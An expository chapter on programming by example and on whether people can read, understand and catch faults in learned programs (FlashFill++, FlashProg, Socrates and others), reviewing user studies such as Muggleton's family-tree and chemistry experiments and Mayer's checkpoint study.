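The FlashFill++ program is far easier to read than Flash Fill's, which is a block of search patterns with variable names like "kth_match_83". But the two programs give different outputs on some inputs.

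| Name | Number | Flash Fill | FlashFill++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Walker | 623179 | D-6231#walker | D-6231#walker |
| David Walker | 62317 | D-623#walker | D-6231#walker |
| Ada King Lovelace | 623179 | A-6231#lovelace | A-6231#king |
| Plato | 623179 | P-6231#plato | error |

Given a three-word name, the unreadable program takes the last word and the readable one takes the second. P1 and P3 differ in the same way, but here Codex has named the second word "last_name". Before the renaming, a reader had to look at the instruction to find out what the variable held. Now she may rely on the variable name, which is wrong for Ada King Lovelace because the variable holds "King". Someone who knows Python can still see the mistake if she reads the code as well as the variable name.

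FlashFill++ can also write the same learned program in several languages, but the versions don't always give the same result, so checking one doesn't fully check the others. For example, the Python version stops with an error on "Plato" because there is no second word. The version in PowerFx, a Microsoft formula language, takes the last of the first two words and returns "plato".

Cambronero and colleagues report that FlashFill++ produces more readable code than earlier systems. In a user study by Drosos and colleagues, data scientists worked more effectively and efficiently with Wrex than when they wrote the code by hand. Participants also said that the readable code let them verify what the program would do and made them trust the tool more. These results are evidence that professionals want to see the code, but weaker evidence that seeing it makes them better at finding faults, because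 the study compared Wrex with writing code by hand and the remarks about verifying were the participants' own impressions.

A snippet in Drosos and colleagues' paper shows why the impression might be too generous. Its three short statements turn "Doug Funnie" into "D.F." by taking the first and last runs of capital letters in the name. That description sounds right, but the code turns "Ronald McDonald" into "R.D." instead of "R.M."

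### Turning the program into English

Most spreadsheet users don't read Python. FlashProg, a tool built by Mayer and colleagues, translates its programs into English, partly in response to complaints about an earlier system, SMARTedit. SMARTedit gave users instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold".

FlashProg does the translation with templates that its designers wrote by hand. Take the program

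PosPair(Pos(Line(1), 1), Pos(Line(1), −1))

Pos picks out a position in a line, and PosPair takes the text between two positions. Line numbers start at zero, so Line(1) is the second line. Character positions start at one, and −1 is the end of the line. The translation starts with the innermost parts of the program and works outwards. The table shows how the translation improves as the designers add rules.

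| Rules | Translation |
|---|---|
| one template for each instruction | extract the string between the character number 1 of line 1 and the character number −1 of line 1 |
| plus rules for turning numbers into words | extract the string between the beginning of the second line and the end of the second line |
| plus an idiom | extract the second line |

The idiom is a rule for a common combination. When the first position is at the beginning of a line and the second is at the end of the same line, the rule replaces the whole expression with "extract" and the name of the line.

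The first translation is clumsy and also misleading, because most people would take "line 1" to be the first line. The second set of rules fixes this, but only because a designer remembered how the language numbers lines. If the designer had made a mistake, the translation of every program that used the instruction would have named the wrong line in smooth English. Mayer and colleagues point out that designers have to update the rules by hand whenever the language changes, and that the result depends on the order of the rules. An idiom can also hide parts of the program that the user might want to change, so Mayer and colleagues let the user switch to the code, which is always complete.

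The words in a translation can also have technical meanings. In one example from Mayer and colleagues, a user wants the list of authors from each entry in a bibliography. The correct program takes everything from the first space to the first full stop after a word in "CamelCase". Programmers use that term for words run together with capitals inside them, like "FlashFill", but FlashProg also counts "Wang" as CamelCase. Mayer and colleagues admit that the logic would not be obvious even to a programmer.

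The user doesn't have to invent that program, though. FlashProg's Program Navigation feature lets her replace one part of a program at a time. In the system's first attempt at the bibliography example, the part that finds the start looks right, but the part that finds the end is too specific to the example she gave. She clicks on that part and gets a menu of up to five alternatives. Each is listed with the number of highlighted passages in her document that it would add, remove or change, and she can hover over it to see the result. She picks the first alternative and gets the correct program.

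The system stores its programs as combinations of parts, so two menus of five alternatives each, plus the current choices, cover 36 programs, all of which reproduce the examples. However, the system may rank the intended part sixth or lower, in which case the user won't find it in the menu. And as with FlashProg's questions, if two alternatives give the same result on the current document, the user has no basis for choosing between them.

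In a study with 29 people, Mayer and colleagues found that Program Navigation reduced errors. They compared the tool with and without the program viewer, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the English descriptions from the effect of the menu.

Systems can also present a program as a diagram or a demonstration. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) had 20 non-programmers teach football tactics to a system in mixed reality. The user acts out a move while explaining it, and a model that handles images and text writes a program. The system then shows the user a flow diagram of the program's decisions and has a virtual player perform the move with a commentary. In one tactic, the player draws a defender to one side and receives the ball, then passes to a teammate if the defender follows,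 or shoots if the defender stays with the teammate.

The diagram makes it easy to see if a branch is missing, but the conditions on the branches are harder to check. The program has to express "the defender follows" as an exact test on positions and directions, and the user sees the result only in the situations that the virtual player acts out. The participants corrected their programs to match what they wanted and found the system easy to use. The study tested the whole cycle of teaching and correcting, so it is hard to say how much the diagram contributed.

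### A sentence beside the code

FlashProg generates its English from the code, and the same program always produces the same words. Hypothesis Search, a method that Wang and colleagues tried on grid puzzles, has a language model write a rule in English first and then write Python programs to carry it out. The user gets a sentence that anyone can read and a program that a computer can test on the examples.

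The test applies only to the program. Suppose a model writes "shorten the first name to its initial and keep the surname", and then writes P3, which keeps the second word. P3 reproduces both examples, so it passes. The user approves the sentence because it describes what she wants, but the program gets the first three-word name wrong.

If the program fails on an example, the model may also revise the code without updating the sentence, which then no longer describes what the code does. Or the sentence may be so vague that several programs fit it, like the instruction to "expand or duplicate" a pattern, and the reader can't tell from it which one the code implements. In each of these cases, the code passes every example, so the system reports no failure. The English explanations that language models write for finished programs have the same weakness. To find a mismatch, someone has to read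 the code and compare it with the sentence, or check the sentence against the program's outputs on new inputs.

A recent experiment suggests what a system would lose if it kept the sentence and dropped the code. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plays small games from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules. It writes them as a program, and the system replays every move so far and reports each one that the program predicts wrongly.

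The researchers replaced the program with prose notes in ten of the hardest games. The score, which combines the levels completed with the number of actions used relative to human beginners, fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. When they kept the program but removed the replay, the score fell to 62.3%. In one game without the replay, the model changed its program to fix a problem on the current level, and the share of past moves that the program predicted correctly dropped from 97.7% to 65.2%.

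Code is valuable because a machine can check it against past moves, which it can't do with prose. But this check only covers moves that have already happened. In another game, the model treated single-use refuelling stations as reusable. Schema normally stops as soon as a prediction fails. With that safeguard switched off, the model continued for 42 more actions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. These results show how well a machine plays with each kind of record, but not which kind a person would check more reliably.

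### A language that only a network can run

All of these methods give the reader something whose meaning can be looked up, even if that takes a long time. Some learning systems invent a language in which this isn't possible. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a vocabulary of numbered symbols that mean nothing. One neural network turns the examples into a sequence of these symbols, and another carries out the sequence on an input, one symbol at a time. Training adjusts both networks until the outputs are right, and it penalises using many different symbols, so the system learns to reuse a few.

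The advantage is that nobody has to design a language by hand. In one test, the system learned to shift a sequence left by one to five places, and the researchers then asked for shifts of six to ten. It got 99% right, while the other methods they tried got 3% or less. In a test that required combining operations it had seen only separately, it got 91%, and the best other method got 29%.

Some of the resulting programs look readable. The researchers found that symbol 231 shifts the sequence by one place and symbol 476 shifts it by two. A shift of three is "231 231 231", and a shift of four is "231 476 231". For a shift of eight, which the system had not seen in training, it used 231 four times and 476 twice, which adds up correctly.

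The researchers had to work out what the symbols do by comparing them with tasks they already understood. The name "231" is no less informative than "p1", but a person can read the two rules that define p1, one for fathers and one for mothers. Only the network defines 231, so no text states what the symbol will do to an unfamiliar kind of input. The reader can learn how many steps the program has and which ones repeat, but she has to run a step to find out what it does.

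Even the list of symbols can differ from what the network runs. After its first guess, the system searches for a better program by making many small adjustments, which it can do because it treats each position as a mixture of symbols. A position that is 90% symbol 231 and 10% symbol 476, for example, would be printed as 231. The search pushes each mixture towards a single symbol, but the system runs the final mixtures without rounding them. Macfarlane and colleagues chose not to round because rounding could change the behaviour of the program the search had found. Without the search, the system got none of the longer shifts right, so its success on them depends on programs that the printed list only approximates.

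## Experiments on whether people can follow a learned program

Rules written in logic are a good test of how well people can follow a learned program, because they are at the opposite extreme from numbered symbols that only a network can run. The best-known experiments come from inductive logic programming, and they test a standard that the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988.

### Michie's three criteria

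Michie wanted to judge learning systems by how accurate their predictions were and how well people could understand what they had learned. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues set out his three criteria. A system meets the *weak* criterion if it uses sample data to do better on later data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it can also "communicate its internal updates in explicit symbolic form". It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if that communication is also "operationally effective", which means that the user must understand it and be able to work out what follows from it.

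For example, a neural network that gets better at shortening names as it sees more of them meets the weak criterion. A learner that prints P3 meets the strong one, even if nobody reads it. Whether it meets the ultra-strong one depends on how reading P3 affects a person's performance.

Researchers could easily measure accuracy but had no agreed way to measure understanding. Muggleton and colleagues think this is why later definitions of machine learning, such as Tom Mitchell's in the 1990s, kept only accuracy, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. To bring back understanding as a criterion, they turned the ultra-strong criterion into a comparison. The system must teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than they would after studying the examples alone. The comparison sets no minimum score, so a group that improves from 20% to 40% correct after reading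 the rules satisfies it, even though its members would still make too many mistakes to be relied on to check a program.

### Comprehensibility as a number

Muggleton and colleagues make the comparison by measuring comprehensibility, which they define as how accurately people apply a program to new cases. The score, written C(S, P), depends on both the group of people S and the program P, so the same program can score differently for logicians and accountants. The formal definition also requires that the new cases be a random sample of those the program could apply to, and that people answer "without further sight" of the program.

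The ultra-strong criterion compares two variants of the score. C(S, E) is the accuracy of people who have studied only a set of examples, E. C(S, M(E)) is the accuracy of people who have studied the program that a learner, M, produced from those examples. The learner meets the criterion if C(S, M(E)) is higher than C(S, E).

The researchers also predicted that readers who understand a program, as shown by a high score, would answer faster and be able to give it a meaningful name. Readers who take a long time to name it would probably get the name wrong. The researchers expected a helper to make a program easier to understand if it makes the program shorter.

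### Seventy-eight students and a family tree

The researchers ran their first experiment in April 2016 at the University of Osnabrück in Germany. Schmid and colleagues published the results in 2017, and Muggleton and colleagues included them in their 2018 paper, so the two papers share the same 78 participants. All were cognitive science students who had passed at least one course in Prolog, the logic programming language used in the test.

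The students worked through four programs about a family tree of 17 people, for the relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Every program called its relation "p", so the students had to work out the meaning from the rules. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw the codes "q1" and "q2" and two-letter codes for the people. For each student, two of the four programs included a helper relation meaning "parent", labelled only "p1". Some students had to suggest a name for "p" before answering any questions, and others afterwards.

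Each program came with seven questions. For grandparent, five of them asked whether "p" held between two people, such as Bill and Bob, and offered the answers "true", "false" and "don't know". The other two asked for a missing person, such as who X could be if "p" held between X and Bob, and offered four possible answers and "don't know". A student who guessed at random among the answers other than "don't know" would average three correct out of seven.

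The table gives the average scores. It also gives the size of each program, in occurrences of relations and variables.

| Program, in the order shown | Size without / with helper | Students who named it correctly | Score with correct name | Score with wrong name | Score with no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 / 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 36 / 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 3.40 |
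| Great-grandparent | 96 / 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 30 / 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

Students who could name a relation applied it better in all four programs. The gap was widest for ancestor, where 39 students gave a wrong name, typically one that was too general, such as "related". Those 39 scored about as well as if they had guessed, even though they knew Prolog and had a correct program of only four rules to read.

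The ancestor program is recursive, meaning that its definition refers to itself: a parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. Recursion is hard for beginners, but the experiment can't show that it caused the low scores, because everyone saw the programs in the same order, with ancestor last. The researchers acknowledge that the students may have been tired or losing interest by then. Great-grandparent was by far the longest program without a helper, yet it had the highest average score. The order may have helped there too, since the students had just practised on two similar relations. Schmid and colleagues planned a follow-up that would vary the order.

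Grandfather was the shortest program, but only 28 students named it correctly. One reason may be that the coded version replaces "father" with q1 and "mother" with q2. A reader can't tell from the rules which is which, so "grandmother" fits as well as "grandfather". The grandparent and great-grandparent programs treat fathers and mothers alike, so a reader can work out their names from the structure of the rules.

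Students might answer well because they have recognised the relation, or they might recognise it by working through the questions. In a pilot test with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, some wrote names for the relations on their question sheets before answering, without being told to. This suggests they found names useful. But in the main experiment, telling students to think of a name first did not generally improve their scores. Students who answered faster also tended to score higher, but time accounted for only about 14% of the variation in scores (correlation −0.38).

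### Meaningful names and the helper

Students who saw "father" and "mother" had higher average scores on all four programs than students who saw codes. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03), though it was close to significant for great-grandparent (p = 0.069).

The evidence for the helper is weaker. It reduced great-grandparent from eight rules to three, which should have made the program much easier to follow. It seems to have helped only students who had the coded names and answered the questions before naming the relation, and even there the p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The students saw great-grandparent under four combinations of names and instructions. Even if the helper made no difference, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about 31% of the time.

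Schmid and colleagues nevertheless report in their introduction that the more the new helpers shorten a description, the easier it is to understand. In their summary of the results, they more cautiously call the prediction "partially" confirmed. On this evidence, a designer can't assume that a shorter program with an unnamed helper will be easier to read than a longer one without it.

Who reads the programs seems to matter at least as much. At Imperial, 13 of the 16 students answered every question correctly, with or without meaningful names or helpers. Schmid and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on expertise and might be stronger, or different, for people new to Prolog. The Osnabrück averages also leave out six students who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. If those students were trying, they found the programs hardest, and leaving them out makes the programs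 look slightly easier to understand than they were.

### What seven questions can detect

The researchers chose the test cases themselves, although the definition of comprehensibility calls for random ones. Random cases would not have worked well here because the family tree has 272 ordered pairs of different people, and the first person is a grandparent of the second in only 16 of them. Five random pairs would usually include none of the 16, so a student could score well by answering "false" every time. In the grandparent test, "true" is the right answer to four of the five true-or-false questions. The exception is the question that lists Bob and Bill in the wrong order.

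This choice affects which misunderstandings the test can detect. A student who took the grandparent program to mean "ancestor" would get full marks, because no question involves a parent and child or a great-grandparent. A student who took it to mean "grandfather" would get five out of seven, missing the question about Mary and her grandchild Jo and answering "Bill" where the right answer is "Bill or Alice". "Grandfather" was one of the wrong names students gave, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 5.04.

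A question about Ted and his son Bob would have been a distinguishing input for the "grandparent" and "ancestor" readings of the program, just as "Ada King Lovelace" is for P1 and P3. Seven questions can show that a reader roughly understands the program, but a reader who answers them all correctly may still have a different program in mind.

### Forty-three students and an invented chemistry

A student who recognises "grandparent" can answer the questions from what she already knows about families. Muggleton and colleagues removed this advantage in the second experiment, in December 2016, by disguising the relation as chemistry. The 43 participants were again cognitive science students from Osnabrück with a good background in Prolog and logic.

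The students read that they worked in a laboratory and had tested substances called aa, ab and so on for two reactions, q1 and q2. The fact q1(ab, ac), for example, meant that ab goes into reaction q1 and ac comes out. They also saw ten test results, five pairs of substances with an exothermic (heat-releasing) connection and five without. From these, an ILP system called Metagol had learned four rules:

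- exothermic(X, Y) if q1(X, Z) and q1(Z, Y)
- exothermic(X, Y) if q1(X, Z) and q2(Z, Y)
- exothermic(X, Y) if q2(X, Z) and q2(Z, Y)
- exothermic(X, Y) if q2(X, Z) and q1(Z, Y)

A pair of substances is exothermic if two reactions in a row, whichever they are, lead from the first to the second. The grandparent relation has the same form, with "parent" in place of "reaction".

The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. One group of 22 tried to find the rules themselves, took a seven-question test, saw Metagol's rules, and then took another test of the same form. The other 21 did an unrelated task to fill the time, saw Metagol's rules, and took the test once.

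Of the 22 students who looked for the rules, 13 wrote something down and one got the rules right. Another wrote only the last of the four rules, which covers two of the five exothermic pairs. A third defined what was not exothermic and counted everything else as exothermic, which gets two of the five negative results wrong. Both students could have found their mistakes by checking their rules against the results in front of them.

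| Group | Score before seeing the rules | Score after seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for the rules first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules at once | no test | 4.33 |

These averages leave out the student who found the rules, who got full marks on both tests. Including that student would raise the first group's averages only slightly, to 2.00 and 5.32.

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 may overstate the effect of reading the rules. By the second test, the students had spent longer with the material and had already answered a matching set of questions. The group that saw the rules from the start had no such practice and scored 4.33. The gap between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant, so practice may have made little difference. Comparing 1.76 with 4.33 avoids the problem and gives a benefit of about 2.6 questions instead of 3.5. That difference is 3.7 standard errors, too large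 to attribute to chance.

The score of 1.76 is also lower than the three out of seven that guessing would give, probably because many students chose "don't know", which earned no points. This low baseline makes the rules look more helpful. The students who saw the rules at once scored only 1.3 questions more than guessing would give.

In both comparisons, people did better with the learned rules than with the examples alone, so Metagol met the ultra-strong criterion for these readers and this task. But the students who had the rules still missed 25% to 38% of the questions, and someone who so often cannot tell what a rule will do would have trouble noticing when it does the wrong thing.

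Muggleton and colleagues conclude that people find a class of relational concepts hard to discover but easy to understand once they have an abstract explanation. The experiment contains one such concept, which everybody knows from family trees. It was probably hard to discover because the setting was unfamiliar and the whole session took only about 20 minutes.

No group received the explanation in a form other than logic, either. The phrase "two reactions in a row" or a simple diagram might have taught the students as much as the four rules did, or more. The experiment gives good evidence that a correct rule helps more than ten examples, but no evidence that logic is an especially readable way to state the rule.

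### With the program still in view

According to the definition, readers should answer without seeing the program again. In the family experiment, students could still see it at least some of the time. The first page for each problem showed the facts, the tree and the program, and the next page showed them again with either the first question or the request for a name. Students could not return to earlier pages, and it is unclear from the published description whether the program stayed on screen for the remaining questions. For the chemistry experiment, the researchers don't say what the students could see while answering.

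The students could therefore have been looking up the rules each time, which makes their scores an uncertain guide to what they remembered and to whether the machine had taught them anything in the everyday sense. This matters less for checking, because a person checking a program normally has it in front of her. Being able to look up the rules also makes the ancestor result more worrying, since at least some of the difficulty must have come from working out the rules rather than remembering them.

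### Understanding a wrong rule perfectly

Every program in both experiments was correct, so a student who followed the rules accurately also gave the right answers about the family or the chemicals, and one score measured both. With a faulty program, a student can follow the rules accurately and still give wrong answers.

Suppose Metagol had returned only the rule that one of the students proposed, q2 followed by q1. In the family tree, this rule finds a father's mother but misses the other three grandparents. A reader who understood the rule perfectly and trusted it would get two of the seven grandparent questions right, which is worse than guessing. If the examiner marked her answers against the faulty rule, she would get all seven right. Neither score would show whether she had noticed that the rule was wrong.

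Muggleton and colleagues limit their prediction that people will do better after seeing a learned program to cases where the machine learning is effective. That condition is reasonable in a study of teaching, where the experimenter already knows that the lesson is true. But a person checking a learned program has to find out whether the learning was effective.

The students had no reason to question the rules, and they could get full marks without noticing that "an even number of reactions" fits the ten test results as well as "two reactions" does. The two hypotheses give different predictions for a chain of four reactions, but the longest chain in the students' data had three. A chemist who planned to use the rules on other substances would need to know which hypothesis was right.

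All the participants also had training in logic, which most users of a tool like Flash Fill lack. The researchers were already running another experiment with people who had no background in logic or programming, using rules translated into ordinary language.

### How researchers use the criterion now

Later studies have built on the two experiments instead of repeating them. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) treats the chemistry result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. It uses two simple games, with explanations in words and pictures and participants from various backgrounds, and reports that explanations can also make people perform worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) continues that work by examining how people reuse concepts they have already learned. Neither study shows whether a new group of students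 would get the same scores if they saw the four family programs in a different order.

Researchers have since applied Michie's hardest test to language models. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a separate study with nearly the same title as the 2018 paper, reports that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy.

People have also retold the original result as a more general claim. In *Inductive Programming Lecture 6 Comprehensibility*, Muggleton (2024) presents both experiments to students and states the result as "Machines can teach Humans unfamiliar concepts". That is true of one concept and one group of students who knew Prolog, but the experiments can't show how many other concepts or readers it holds for.

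*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, applies Michie's criteria to AI more generally. It classes AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, and most modern machine learning as meeting only the weak criterion. Under the book's definitions, a strong system must provide hypotheses and explanations, and an ultra-strong one must be able to teach the hypothesis to a human. These shortened definitions omit the comparison with people who have only the examples, which Muggleton and colleagues needed to run an experiment.

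## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong program

The Osnabrück students saw only correct programs, so they never had to decide whether a program was right. Participants in studies of programming by example have a harder task, because the system's first program often fits the examples but goes wrong on other inputs, and they have to notice this and get the system to change it. Mayer and colleagues ran such a study to compare three aids to checking: the outputs alone, the outputs with a readable program, and the outputs with questions from the system.

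### Three files with hidden checkpoints

The participants used FlashProg to pull data out of text files. A user highlights a few passages, such as two names in a long list, and FlashProg learns a program that highlights the rest and puts the results in a table. All but one of the 29 people who finished the study had programmed before.

Each participant worked on three files from customers: a list of bank addresses, the text of an Amazon search for "chair", and a log of five bioinformatics experiments. The researchers chose files with ambiguities that participants would have to find and resolve. For example, the postal code in the bank list was ambiguous, and the obvious way of extracting data from the log missed one of the five experiments.

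Before the study, the researchers worked through the tasks themselves and chose 31 values as hidden checkpoints because they needed special attention. They counted how many checkpoints each participant got wrong and never told participants about their mistakes. Counting checkpoints kept a single oversight from distorting the results. Someone who overlooked a main record in the log would make more than 140 individual errors but would miss only two checkpoints.

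The basic interface showed the highlighted document, the table of results, and a miniature map of the highlighting in the scroll bar, where a missing record appeared as a gap. A second interface added the program in English, with menus of alternatives for its parts. A third added questions from the system, a feature called Conversational Clarification. Each participant used all three interfaces, one per file. The files always came in the same order, but the researchers varied which interface was used for each.

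### Questions made from disagreements

To find a question, FlashProg makes ten alternatives to its top-ranked program by swapping parts of it for others that also fit the examples. It then runs the top-ranked program and an alternative through the document until their highlights first differ. One program may highlight a passage that the other skips, or they may highlight overlapping passages that start or end in different places.

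The user then chooses which passage FlashProg should highlight, or answers "nothing". A chosen passage becomes a new positive example, but if she answers "nothing", the passages offered become negative examples. FlashProg then learns again from the longer list of examples and looks for another disagreement.

In an example from Mayer and colleagues, a user wants to extract each author's name from a bibliography. One program highlights "C. D. Richards" and another only "D. Richards", so FlashProg shows her both. It also has her decide whether the word "and" between two authors belongs in the result. Two rounds of questions are enough to reach the right program. In their user study, no one needed more than five rounds for any one kind of data.

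The choices come from a limited number of rival programs, so the right answer may not be among them. If it isn't, the user has to notice that every choice is wrong and highlight the correct passage by hand.

### What the readable program and the questions changed

The table compares the two additions with the basic interface. The last two rows show how many participants used each addition and how useful they rated it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

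| | Readable program | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the checkpoints | fewer (p = 0.06) | fewer (p = 0.01) |
| Time to finish | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Confidence in the finished result | no significant difference | higher (p = 0.07) |
| Trust in the program on other inputs | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Participants who used it | 13 of 29 (45%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
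| Average usefulness | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Mayer and colleagues call both reductions in errors significant, but a p-value of 0.06 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study is therefore good evidence that questions help people who would otherwise only look at the outputs, and weaker evidence that a readable program helps them. Mayer and colleagues found no significant difference between the readable program and the questions, so we can't tell from this study whether questions work better than reading.

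It is also unclear how the readable program helped, if it did. Fewer than half the participants used it, although FlashProg opened the program view automatically. Of the 13 who used it, nine did not report using the menus of alternatives. One of the 13 loved a feature that highlights the text matching each part of the program, and said it helped her see "things that were misunderstood". Another found the program understandable but could not see how to modify it.

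The researchers suggest that people with the program view may have caught more errors simply because they looked at the screen for longer. The completion times don't support this, since they did not differ significantly, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. If the suggestion is right, any panel that kept people looking at their results might have worked as well as the program. Researchers could test this by giving another group a panel with no useful information.

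Experienced programmers did hardly any better than the others, with a correlation of −0.09 between experience and errors. People who made more errors tended to be less sure of their results, but this correlation was only slightly stronger and still weak (−0.25, p = 0.07).

The participants' caution about other inputs was reasonable, since FlashProg's questions cover only the document on the screen. Seeing the program's text did not raise people's trust either, even though the text specifies what the program does on every input.

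The checkpoints were in the same document, so they measured errors in the outputs, not in the program. Someone who accepted P3 for a column of two-word names would have had a perfect score. Mayer and colleagues chose the tasks partly because people repeat such work on similar files, but they counted errors only in the files the participants worked on.

More than 50 other people started the study but stopped before finishing the last task, so fewer than four in ten completed it. The error figures include the tasks these people finished but not the ones they abandoned. If the people who struggled most with the basic interface gave up, that interface would look better than it was. The confidence figures come only from the 29 people who finished, and they were probably more patient than most users.

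### Why reading the code may not reassure

Le and colleagues observed that reading a learned program does not give users enough confidence in it, even when they can program. They say this is because the programs can be hard to read and users are unsure what they want in unusual cases, which may or may not appear in the data.

Better notation would help only with the first problem.

This observation comes from people who build such tools, and they give no figures for it. They cite Mayer and colleagues' study as consistent with it, but three researchers worked on both papers, so the two are not independent.

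### Developers who could reject part of a program

Most systems that learn programs from examples don't let a user point out a fault she sees in the code. She has to think of an example that the program gets wrong. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, gave people a way to respond to the code itself.

Suppose a developer wants the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text. After a few examples, the system offers a program that lists the pairs and returns the one that comes first in the alphabet. She can see that this is wrong from the instruction "min", which takes the minimum. But in all her examples so far, the most frequent pair also comes first in the alphabet among the pairs the program compares. To rule the program out, she has to invent a text where this isn't so, such as "xyzzzy", for which the answer is "zz".

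In Peleg and colleagues' system, a user can mark "min" as something that must not appear again, and can mark parts of the program that the system must keep. Next to each instruction, the system shows the value the program has computed up to that point, so the user can follow an example through the code line by line.

The researchers tested the system on 32 developers, 16 who worked in industry and 16 who were computer science students. The programs were in Scala, which only eight of the developers had used before. The researchers randomly divided the developers into three groups. One group could respond only with examples, another could only mark parts of the code, and a third could do both. Nobody could reject a program without giving an example or marking part of the code.

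The three tasks were to find the most frequent word in a text, count the lines that contain text, and make a histogram, which counts how often each number occurs in a list. Peleg and colleagues report how many developers accepted a program and how many of those programs worked. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of wrong programs that developers accepted. The table shows totals across the three tasks.

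| How developers could respond | Sessions | Programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 33 | 32 | 4 (13%) |
| Marking code only | 27 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Both | 32 | 29 | 5 (17%) |

Overall, the developers accepted 85 programs, of which 15 were wrong. The programs were at most six instructions long, and the developers could see the code. Eight of the 15 were for counting lines with text, which sounds like the simplest of the three tasks. This may be because a program that mishandles blank lines still gives the right count for a file that has none.

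The numbers are too small to rank the groups confidently. The researchers suggest why people who could only mark code might miss more faults. Each example a developer adds lets her watch the program work on another case, while people who only marked code saw it work only on the initial example. A developer can remove every instruction that looks suspicious and still accept a program that fails on a second input.

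Developers who could only mark code took a median of 50 to 61 seconds per round, depending on the task, compared with 71 to 168 seconds for those who could only give examples. But the marking group took more rounds, with medians of 8 to 15 compared with 2 to 4, and the total time did not differ significantly. Developers who could do both used examples for only about a third of their feedback.

People who had only examples sometimes became very frustrated. In the histogram task, 10 of the 11 people in that group accepted a program that worked but was not the one the researchers had in mind. Many of these programs contained a useless instruction, such as one that converts a lookup table into a lookup table. The program gives the same outputs with or without that instruction, so no example can remove it. One developer complained about "nonsense functions" that would not go away and said, "I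 just wanted to shake it".

### Answers that people get wrong

When the system asks the questions, users don't have to invent examples, but they still have to answer correctly. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often people give correct answers.

Researchers compared two kinds of question. In a labelling question, the system shows an input and the user supplies the complete output, such as a whole table. In a multiple-choice question, the system describes a situation in words and the user chooses what should happen. The researchers built a tool called Socrates that writes multiple-choice questions.

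In one example, a user called Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She demonstrates this by editing one photo, in which she is the only person smiling and the only blonde person. A program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling therefore fits her demonstration, and so does one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde.

Socrates describes a photo that may not exist, instead of having Alice label a crowded one. In the described photo, Alice is blonde and smiling, person X is smiling but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but not smiling. Alice chooses who should stay unblurred: only herself, herself and X, herself and Y, or none of these. Choosing only herself rules out both wrong programs.

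To write such a question, Socrates first finds conditions under which pairs of candidate programs must give different results. It combines these into a short description of a situation that separates as many pairs as possible. It then groups the programs by what they would do in that situation and merges the groups until there are at most four, of roughly equal size. Each group becomes one answer. A language model, GPT-4o, then translates the question from logical formulas into English. Nothing checks the translation, although Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of an error negligible because the formulas are simple.

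A question of this kind covers a whole class of inputs. For the column of names, it might be, "If a name has three or more words, should the program keep the second word or the last?" The answer separates P1 from P3 for every such name. But the user has to imagine the names. She may choose "the last" while thinking of Ada King Lovelace and not realise that the program will then keep "Jr." from Martin Luther King Jr.

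### Eighteen students and four kinds of task

Barnaby and colleagues ran a user study with 18 computer science students who had programming experience. Each student worked on three of four kinds of task: reorganising tables, reorganising JSON (a format for nested data), editing batches of photos, and searching for photos. For each of their three kinds, they used Socrates on one task and a labelling system on another. They read a description of what the program should do, studied an example, and answered the system's questions.

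| Kind of task | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, labelling | Seconds per question, multiple choice | Seconds per question, labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Photo search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. Guessing doesn't explain it either, although multiple-choice answers are much easier to guess than tables. Even if everyone who didn't know the answer guessed between just two choices, about 77% would have known it, still well above 64.1%. The differences in time were mostly small, and only the one for tables was statistically significant.

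The labelling mistakes had several causes. With tables, people mostly miscounted or mistyped. One participant who had to count the messages for each address wrote two instead of three.

In one photo task, participants had to select a bicycle that was partly hidden in the background. One selected nothing, and another selected two wrong objects. The software that labels objects had also missed two other bicycles, which made the task more confusing. Both participants may have understood what the program should do and still failed to find the bicycle. The photo results are therefore weak evidence about how people would do with a column of names, where a user can read "Ada King Lovelace" and type "A. Lovelace" in a few seconds.

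In one JSON task, participants had to match each object's name with its ID number, but one object had no ID. The correct program listed that object with an empty value, and a participant left it out. This counted as a mistake because the researchers had a different program in mind, but it was a reasonable choice, since the printed excerpt of the instructions doesn't mention objects without an ID. As with the name "Plato" in the column of names, a user may have no intention for such a case until it arises.

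### From one wrong answer to a wrong program

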